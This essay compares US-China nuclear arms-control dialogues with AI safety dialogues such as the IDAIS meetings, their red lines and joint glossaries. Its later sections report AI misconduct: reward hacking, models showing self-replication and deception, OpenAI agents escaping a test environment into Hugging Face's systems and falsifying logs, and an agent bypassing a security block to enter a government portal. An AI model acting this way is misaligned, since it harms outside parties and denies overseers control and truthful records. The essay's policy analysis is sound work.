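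The disagreement over definitions reflected a real dispute over whether Washington would accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that it could not protect itself from Chinese retaliation. Chinese experts asked at every stage for a clear statement that it did. The Americans explained that some of their officials feared China's leaders would take such a statement as appeasement and act more boldly in a crisis. The Chinese came to understand that the United States lived with its vulnerability in practice, but they wanted this to become common knowledge, which worried the Americans. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu (2024), a Chinese participant in more recent talks, still argued that if Washington and Moscow could build such a framework during the Cold War, Washington and Beijing could too.

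On missile defence, the Chinese experts used the American arms controllers' own theory. American officials said their defences could not stop a large Chinese attack and so did not threaten China. The Chinese answered that they planned only to retaliate with whatever missiles survived an American first strike, and that even a small defence might stop most of those.

The two sides agreed less about how a war might start. Most Chinese experts worried less than the Americans about accidental escalation. When they discussed a war over Taiwan, each side thought it had more at stake than the other and that its threats would therefore be more believable. A war in which each government believed this of itself would be extremely dangerous.

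The experts also disagreed about transparency. The Americans wanted China to say how many weapons it had and how many it planned to build. The Chinese said that the stronger country had a duty to be open, because secrecy protects a small force from a first strike. They pointed out that the United States would not say how much missile defence it wanted.

The talks seem to have changed the most minds about no first use. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in Roberts's collection that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's policy was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances.

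### The build-up

At a meeting described by Pacific Forum (2018), Chinese participants said their country still wanted a "lean and effective" nuclear force. Li wrote in Roberts's collection that China had no plan to match the United States in the number of nuclear weapons. In 2021, independent analysts studying satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of 2024.

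Li may still have been right, since the American stockpile was about six times as large. But "lean" was an odd word for a force that had roughly tripled in four years. Perhaps the Chinese experts did not know what their leaders were planning, or the plans changed after they spoke, or they were repeating the official line. In any of these cases, their assurances were poor evidence about the future, however honest they were, because they would probably have said the same things whether or not a build-up was coming.

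The build-up also makes it harder to believe that China's leaders had come to share Zhu's view that people exaggerate the military value of nuclear weapons. The scholars Fravel, Hiim and Trøan attribute the build-up to Chinese fear of changes in American nuclear strategy, according to The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back*, which rejects their argument. If they are right, China did what arms controllers would predict of any country that doubts its ability to retaliate, and what its own experts had been warning about since the first Track 1.5 meetings. Status probably mattered too. Roberts noticed Chinese writers arguing that a small force suited the country's past better than its future.

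Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2026 that China appeared to be racing for parity because it did not want to negotiate from behind. The Soviet Union agreed to limits only once it had roughly caught up. China might likewise become more willing to negotiate later, but this is not guaranteed, and it would help little if the race lasted for decades first.

The test ban has held up better. China has not ratified the treaty, and American officials have accused it of very small secret tests. But whether or not China only adapted, it has not openly tested a weapon in the 30 years since 1996.

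### Talking without a treaty

Some contact continues, and the National Academies still list their dialogue with China's nuclear weapons establishment as in progress. Officials from the two governments held arms-control talks in November 2023, which FCNL's *US China Nuclear Talks Offer Hope Diplomacy and De-escalation* (2023) called rare, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments have agreed on very little about nuclear weapons apart from a statement later in 2024 on keeping them under human control.

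Supporters of the unofficial talks reply that the talks should not be judged by whether they led to treaties. Roberts considers the Track 1.5 dialogue a success because each side learned how the other reasoned and corrected some mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* suggests that foreigners should encourage debate inside China instead of pressing for measures Beijing is unlikely to accept. The talks also cost little, so they were worth the money if they made even one dangerous misunderstanding slightly less likely.

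This is a strong argument, but it depends on the understanding reaching decision-makers. On the American side it sometimes did. Roberts attended most of the meetings and ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, when the United States invited China to hold official talks on strategic stability. Yet he says American policy did not adapt to what the participants learned. By 2009 they had compiled a substantial list of each country's misperceptions, but found that the leaders had little interest in correcting them.

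Experts can also pass on pessimism. After one set of talks in Shanghai, senior officials in China received a summary of the Chinese participants' views. One participant had said the chance to avoid an arms race was gone. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it highly likely that these views contributed to China's decision to suspend official talks.

A government that understands its rival's fears does not always try to calm them. The Americans told the Chinese that they were worried about China keeping nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, since an attack on one kind might destroy the other and start a nuclear war. The Chinese replied that the Americans' worry made them more confident that China had been right to do it.

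## Whether AI safety researchers in the two countries form one community

American and Chinese nuclear experts spent years writing a shared glossary and still could not agree on what "limited" deterrence meant. AI researchers from the two countries signed a joint statement at the first International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting, in October 2023, and participants have signed one at each of the four meetings since. This difference could be because the AI researchers had more in common from the start, or because it is easier to agree on a few pages of text than on a thousand definitions.

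### Five meetings

Four scientists convened the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua, was once president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings.

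The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to keep uncontrolled development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a more specific statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK reported two further red lines. No system should be able to carry out by itself cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or to mislead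 its creators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever enforces them. The line on self-improvement also has a large gap, because a company could automate almost all of its AI research without crossing it if a person approved and helped with each step.

In Venice that September, the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency preparedness, independent audits and research on how to verify safety claims. Under the proposed Safety Assurance Framework, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body could later set common standards and check how each country applied them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names loss of market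 access as one possible penalty and compares the Venice statement to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, which led to the Pugwash conferences.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, now argued from evidence as well as theory. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety testing before and after release. They also repeated the call for red lines and added that other countries must be able to verify compliance. Finally, they wanted more work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add protections afterwards.

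The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 and dealt mainly with criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the meeting's statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these levels into a legal compact. They also wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks. Loss of control comes up only near the end, as one of the wider dangers that the cyberattacks should warn people about.

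The English and Chinese texts differ in places. In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This difference is probably a slip. The footnotes' different definitions of non-state actors could matter more. In English, they include criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while in Chinese they are actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacked on a government's orders might therefore count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese.

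The London statement may concentrate on misuse because the danger had become urgent. Misuse was also easier for the two sides to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals. For the same reason, their agreement is weaker evidence of whether the signatories would accept limits on their own countries.

### Who signed

Haas advised researchers to look for names that recur on lists of delegates. IDAIS published lists for the first four meetings. In the table below, the two national columns leave out the Safe AI Forum's staff.

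| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | Based in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 6 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 7 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 8 |

Bengio, Yao and Russell appear on all four lists, as do Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the last three. Bengio and Hinton, probably the best-known signatories from outside China, both work in Canada. The network therefore connects Chinese scientists with an English-speaking group that is only partly American.

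Few people who build the most advanced AI systems have signed the four IDAIS statements. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Signatories from Chinese companies have included Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. IDAIS lists no signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or DeepSeek on any of the statements.

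The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, said there was "remarkable agreement" about safety and the red lines. This agreement is less surprising because the organisers had invited people who already took extreme risks seriously, but it does show that they could find such people in both countries.

### Values

Haas's first feature of an epistemic community is a shared value. Two Chinese and two Western scholars expressed such a value in April 2026, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired. They were Xue, Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), they agreed that controlling AI mattered more than rivalry between countries, and compared the task to nuclear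 arms control.

Some American leaders who worry about the same danger put more weight on staying ahead of China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once ran OpenAI's safety team. In September 2026 he called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should keep that lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

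Laird and Packard wanted arms control that preserved an American advantage. Amodei also wants an American advantage, but partly so that American companies can slow down. A Chinese researcher might believe him and still be unable to share this aim, because it requires China to stay behind.

### Causal beliefs

The best evidence of a shared causal belief comes from engineers with no diplomatic purpose. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it for a high score on a task, and the system may find a way to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a well-known 2016 case, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same three targets because that earned more points than finishing the race.

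Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, found reports of reward hacking throughout Chinese companies' technical papers. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". OpenAI named the same mechanism as a main reason its agents broke out of a secure test environment that summer and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers at a Chinese and an American company thus explain this kind of failure in the same way.

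A person can believe this without accepting the further claim that more capable systems might seek power or resist being shut down. Some Chinese scientists accept that claim too. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue that AI could threaten human existence and that people should draw red lines in advance. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, an American delegation that went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control came home encouraged.

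A Chinese standards committee has gone some way in the same direction. Its latest AI safety framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments, according to the tech analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, though the committee may not think these dangers likely. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that experts in the two countries share "a very general understanding" of the harmful uses of AI and how to prevent them. This description seems about right for the field as a whole, though the IDAIS signatories agree on more.

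### Tests of validity

AI researchers show this feature more clearly than the nuclear strategists did, because they can run experiments. Researchers in both countries give models standard sets of problems and measure how often the models help with a cyberattack, answer questions about dangerous pathogens or deceive a user. According to the newsletter Import AI, a Chinese study of about 20 Chinese and Western models produced findings that resemble those of Western laboratories. The models had begun to show some ability to replicate themselves and to deceive, and those that reasoned better were generally less safe.

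Since 2025 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has run a platform that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform's four subjects are cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. An American who doubts the results can run similar tests on the same models, whereas Albert Latter had no way to check the Soviet report of an explosion in Kirgizia.

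The tests have limits that would be familiar to the arms controllers. An experimenter can observe a model deceiving a tester, but has to rely on theory to predict what a much more capable model would do with real power. Two scientists could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### A common policy enterprise

The IDAIS signatories share a set of proposals, but the wider field is divided over what to do. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with continuing access while a model is in training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but neither Chinese rules, as Zhao points out, nor any American law gives outside evaluators such a continuing role.

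Open-weight models are another source of disagreement. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer can never recall it. Chinese companies specialise in open-weight models. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, and open weights have become a geopolitical position for China.

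That makes it more impressive that Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which says that delays before release are particularly important for the most advanced open-weight models because their release is irreversible. Bethe had similarly presented Latter's theory about hidden explosions, although it weakened the case for the test ban he supported. However, the signatories did not ask companies to stop releasing open weights. They suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which a Chinese company could do and still release its model.

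By Haas's definition, the regular IDAIS participants are probably a small transnational epistemic community. They share a value, a causal belief, ways of testing claims and a list of policies. Most AI safety researchers in the two countries share the causal belief and the ways of testing claims, but not the list of policies.

### A community in each country

In Adler's account, an American community formed first, and its ideas later reached Soviet experts. The United States has something like a national community of AI safety researchers, spread across universities, non-profits and the safety teams of AI companies, with close colleagues in Canada and Britain. Its members read the same papers and mostly accept the same kinds of experiment.

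AI safety researchers disagree about whether to slow AI development and on what terms. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until companies have shared safety standards. Anthropic said in June that slowing development "would likely be a good thing" but that a pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. Neither statement includes a commitment to slow down alone. The arms controllers also came from several factions, but by 1960 most of them agreed on what to ask the government for.

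China's community is newer and closer to the state. In early 2025 several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an international summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments had set up. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in July the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Elmgren, Singer and Guest write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

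Membership in the association is not enough to show that institutions share a theory. The association's name includes both safety and development, and an institution might join mainly for development. The same is true of an AI governance initiative that 16 Chinese scientific societies launched in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), the societies cover fields as broad as electronics and automation. In Haas's scheme they are professions, and their members could hold almost any view about loss of control.

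Individual careers are better evidence of whether the researchers form one community. Yao, Zeng and Zhang were signing joint statements more than a year before the association existed, and younger researchers at Fudan University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have since joined them. A few senior Chinese scientists therefore joined an international group first and a national organisation followed, which differs from the order of events in Adler's account.

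The ideas probably spread much as Adler described. Much of the vocabulary of loss of control comes from English-speaking researchers, and an American non-profit backed the meetings that produced the red lines. But Chinese scientists now contribute findings of their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists Chinese papers on safer protein models and on measuring the risk that AI agents will replicate themselves, the subject of the first Beijing red line. Keldysh and Millionshchikov left little comparable evidence that they had tested American ideas for themselves.

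### How large is the network?

Concordia AI published its annual report on Chinese AI safety in July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China*. The Korea Times gives three figures from the report. Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen Track 1.5 or Track II discussions since 2023. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported the results of any safety evaluation alongside a model release over the past year.

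A rise of 60 per cent in ten months would double the number of papers in about 15 months if it continued. Research on AI of every kind has also been growing, so safety's share of the total would be a more useful figure. Nor is the rise evidence of contact between the countries. Joint papers would be better evidence, particularly if their authors had run experiments together, as the American and Soviet seismologists did in Kazakhstan. An article signed by thirty people may have required little cooperation among them.

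The dozen discussions were between China and the West, so fewer may have involved Americans. Many people also attend more than one. Pan Xudong of Fudan, Hu Naying of a Chinese state research academy and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum all signed the IDAIS-Shanghai statement and appear among the participants in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Haas would take this overlap as a sign of a real network, but it also means that the twelve dialogues could involve only a few dozen people.

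People who have taken part in unofficial talks on AI safety may come to see the world differently from those who have not. Kimmel asked participants in such talks and veterans of official US–China dialogues to rate 12 possible topics for talks between the governments. The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable. But the veterans gave only two of them a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic on nearly every topic. The veterans have more experience of failed negotiations, though they may know less about AI.

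### The dissenters

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks fears of AI taking over are greatly exaggerated. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to design more capable systems to serve the goals people give them, much as they made jet aircraft safe through years of refinement. If he is right, red lines on self-replication are at best premature, and restrictions on open research would do harm.

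His argument is stronger against confident predictions of catastrophe, which go well beyond the experiments, than against the failures researchers have already observed. A system need not be as intelligent as a person to break into a company's computers. An epistemic community can still exist despite his dissent, since Haas never required a whole profession to agree, and Teller did not share the arms controllers' views. But governments that dislike the community's advice can quote him as a famous scientist who disagrees with it.

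Chinese sceptics tend to accept that humans could lose control of AI but question how much priority the risk deserves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. This is reasonable if one expects to have time to prepare later. The IDAIS scientists argue that preparation must come before the capability, and the speed at which AI has learned to carry out cyberattacks supports their view.

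Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about politically sensitive content and information security. It predicts that proposals about loss of control over AI will make little headway. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's aims for AI seriously constrain Chinese scientists, and that key parts of the Party's idea of safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. A Chinese scientist and a Chinese censor may mean quite different things when they say they want AI to be "controllable".

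Other Chinese critics object to who is giving the warning. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

### Competing companies and dangerous knowledge

Anthropic would gain if governments held back its Chinese competitors, so China Daily's suspicion is understandable. Wilson made a similar charge against the arms controllers, some of whom worked for weapons contractors. But a contractor in the 1960s had one main customer, while AI companies also compete with each other to sell to the public. An AI company that slows down for safety may lose customers within months.

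A company's warning is more believable when acting on it would burden the company. Giving outside evaluators access to Anthropic's training would burden Anthropic and put its secrets at risk, while tighter export controls on China would burden it little. A Chinese reader could therefore sensibly give more weight to the first proposal than to the second, although both appear in the same essay.

Bad practice is also found in more than one country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute's president, Tegmark, is a regular IDAIS participant, so the grades partly reflect the community's own standards. A safety researcher at Alibaba may have more in common with one at Anthropic than either has with a colleague whose job is to release products quickly.

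Sharing safety research is hard because the same knowledge often makes AI more capable. An engineer who finds a way to reduce reward hacking makes a system safer but also produces a better coding assistant, which the company will want to sell. A list of weaknesses AI has found in other people's software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Similarly, seismologists learned from Latter's calculations about cavities how a nuclear test could be hidden, but anyone else could use the same calculations to hide one.

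As a partial solution, Xue proposed in Washington that American and Chinese researchers work together in "safe zones" on safety technology, compatible standards and the monitoring of shared risks. The nuclear laboratories had a similar arrangement in the 1990s, but the Cox Report later made that work look like an opportunity for spying. Both governments would need to agree in writing on what could be shared in a safe zone before anyone had a reason to accuse the researchers of spying.

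### Independence and limits on contact

Several Chinese participants have official duties. Wei Kai, who signed the Shanghai statement, works at a state research academy and is a vice-chair of the group that writes national AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, chairs the group. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the other vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a state security-testing centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced AI and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

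These men have the kind of access that Zhu Guangya had, and they raise the same doubt about whether they can speak freely. If Wei tells an American that China fears loss of control, the American has to consider whether Wei could have said anything else. So far, Wei's position is more informative than Zhu's silence about doctrine, because the Shanghai statement called for international checks on red lines that Wei's own government had not accepted.

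The Western participants have fewer ties to government but more to companies and donors. Bowman works for Anthropic, and the Shanghai list describes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. A few philanthropists provide much of the money for this work. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that one of the largest funders, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was preparing to fund more work on AI between the United States and China. Panofsky's committee also relied on private foundations, which helped it criticise American policy. But if most researchers depend on the same few donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded separately.

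American restrictions may already have affected who attends. In early 2025 the US government put Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its export blacklist. People from both had signed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, but nobody from either signed in Shanghai in July 2025. This could be a coincidence, since participants change each time and the blacklist does not forbid conversation. Still, a scientist whose employer is under sanctions has less reason to trust American colleagues, who have more reason to ask a lawyer before sharing code. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, says the main obstacle to cooperation is political rather than technical, and asks that no new sanctions precede official talks.

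The main limit on the Chinese side is what researchers can disclose. Z.ai published a list of software weaknesses that one of its models had found, and said they were all public already. It later took the list down and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. American law does not generally require public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic revealed several incidents in 2026. Colville found no Chinese paper describing an agent that had escaped from a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside company, but an outsider cannot tell whether this has never happened or has gone unreported.

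Researchers can check each other's claims about released models but have to trust each other about what happens inside the companies. Schaefer thinks that after a major incident in China, the government would probably restrict information, as it did with COVID-19. Chinese members of the network would then be less free than usual to discuss the incident, even though they would know the most about it.

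## Shared terms and joint assessments of AI risk

If an AI system escaped from a company in the United States or China, officials in both countries would have to agree quickly, across two languages, on what had happened. Experts have been working on four projects that could give those officials shared terms or evidence: the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, a new UN scientific panel on AI, and a glossary from an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University. The projects differ mainly in who controls the text.

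| Project | Who settles the text | What a government commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers, after comments from a panel that governments nominate | Nothing, though it may lend its support |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers, after a conference and rounds of comments | Nothing, since governments do not sign |
| UN panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Nothing, since the panel may not prescribe policy |
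| Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | Each side, for its own definitions | Nothing |

### Who backs the assessments

The International AI Safety Report reviews the published evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. All four convenors of the IDAIS meetings worked on the 2025 edition, Bengio as chair and Russell, Yao and Zhang as senior advisers. This overlap helps hold the network together, but it makes the report weaker as independent evidence that Chinese and American experts agree.

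A government that dislikes a finding can object to it or withhold support, but cannot delete it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This process is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes disowning a sentence later awkward for them.

China was among the governments that backed the second edition, published in February 2026. The United States did not, though it had backed the 2025 edition, which experts prepared mostly while Joe Biden was president. Bengio told *Time* that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the contents or to international projects of this kind.

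The UN vote that month suggests that the second reason mattered. The General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the panel in a personal capacity, and its first report was due before a conference in Geneva in July 2026. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and an American official could accept everything the panel found and still object to the UN publishing it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already found the two countries' policy statements at odds over the UN's role.

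Some Chinese experts want to use the safety report in the official dialogue. In September 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS suggested organising the talks around its three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms to society as a whole). She thought misuse by non-state actors offered the best chance of early cooperation. American negotiators could probably accept these headings without endorsing the report's findings, so their acceptance would not show that the two governments agreed about how dangerous AI is.

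The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference of more than 100 researchers in April 2025, and a new edition followed in 2026. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Tsinghua attended the conference. No one from OpenAI or Google DeepMind has signed the IDAIS statements. Researchers from the two companies may have found it easier to take part in the Singapore conference because its document lists questions to study and does not ask companies to stop doing anything.

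### What rivals can safely share

The Singapore Consensus recommends that competitors cooperate, as rival aircraft makers do, on safety research that gives none of them much of an advantage. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to work such as reducing reward hacking, which also improves a company's products.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give more detailed criteria. They ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They conclude that two areas may be suitable: verification research, which develops ways to check that a developer is keeping a promise, and shared protocols, such as an agreed procedure for testing a model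 or handling an incident.

Verification meets these criteria well because both sides must understand an instrument before they trust its readings. The Soviet and American seismologists in Kazakhstan lost little by using the same seismometers. Tests of AI models for biological danger are harder to share, because a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen more infectious reveals which steps matter, and the answers reveal what one's own models can do.

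Several of the paper's co-authors, including Siddiqui and Bengio, belong to the network that would do the joint research, so they have reason to look for safe topics. But anyone can apply their criteria and reach a different answer.

Definitions easily pass all four tests, since nobody can train a better model by learning how the Chinese government defines "incident". This may be why experts from rival countries often start by writing glossaries.

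### Definitions side by side

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026, and each side published three reports on terms, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then gave its own definitions of nine of them (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025).

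The newer method of giving two definitions of one word is useful to officials because they can see where the other side means something different. The nuclear glossary offered a single vocabulary, although the experts who wrote it still disagreed about "limited" deterrence. The weakness of the newer method is that somebody still has to choose a definition before the word can go into an agreement.

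Translation adds to the difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may cover runaway systems, hackers and threats to the state. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival after a *zhineng baofa*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates the term as "intelligence explosion", which researchers use for AI that rapidly improves itself, but notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". An American could therefore read the article as a warning about self-improving AI, while a Chinese official might take it to mean any sudden advance.

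### When is control lost?

Both governments say they want people to remain in control of AI, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping said it should "always remain under human control". But "loss of control" has several meanings, even within China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the idea through two official frameworks. The 2024 version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and eventually compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. The third version also lists models breaking out of test environments, which has already happened.

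The International AI Safety Report's 2025 edition defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the definition matters. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, then moved to contain them. METR, an American group that investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

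| What "loss of control" requires | Does the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|
| AI acts outside human direction | Yes, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| AI acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it | Disputable, because OpenAI could contain the agents but took a week after the attack to trace it to them |
| People have no clear path to regaining control | No |
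| AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | Probably not, because the agents seem to have wanted a better score |

If both governments adopted the wording in the second row, they could agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about what "readily" means. One could say that OpenAI was able to stop the agents as soon as it knew about them, and the other could reply that a company cannot readily stop something it has not noticed.

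They could also argue about "human direction". In June, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when a security measure blocked it. It found a way into a government portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) called this the world's first case of an AI autonomously breaking into a government system. But a person had told the agent to gather such data. An American official could call the case a badly supervised task, and a Chinese official could say the agent had escaped human direction when it bypassed the security measure. If a Chinese company's agent had entered an American portal, the two officials might well have taken opposite sides.

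A government can also use "loss of control" as an excuse. If an agent from one country shuts down a hospital in the other, the first government will want to say that nobody ordered it, whether or not that is true. The second government could then mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Tsinghua CISS warns of the reverse mistake, in which one country takes an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A shared definition cannot prevent either mistake unless it comes with evidence the other side can check, such as logs of the agent's instructions. Logs from Hugging Face would have needed careful checking because the agents had falsified some of them.

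### Liu Chong's proposal

After the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, Liu Chong proposed that the governments begin with a common language for AI risks. Liu works at CICIR, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and had earlier argued for a nuclear framework between the two countries. According to 최's Korean report *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, Liu gave three examples of what the governments should agree on: how much independent action makes a system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk means developers should slow or stop training.

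Liu thinks AI changes too quickly to draw a clear line between safe and unsafe. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. China's frameworks support his point, since the behaviour they describe changed considerably in two years.

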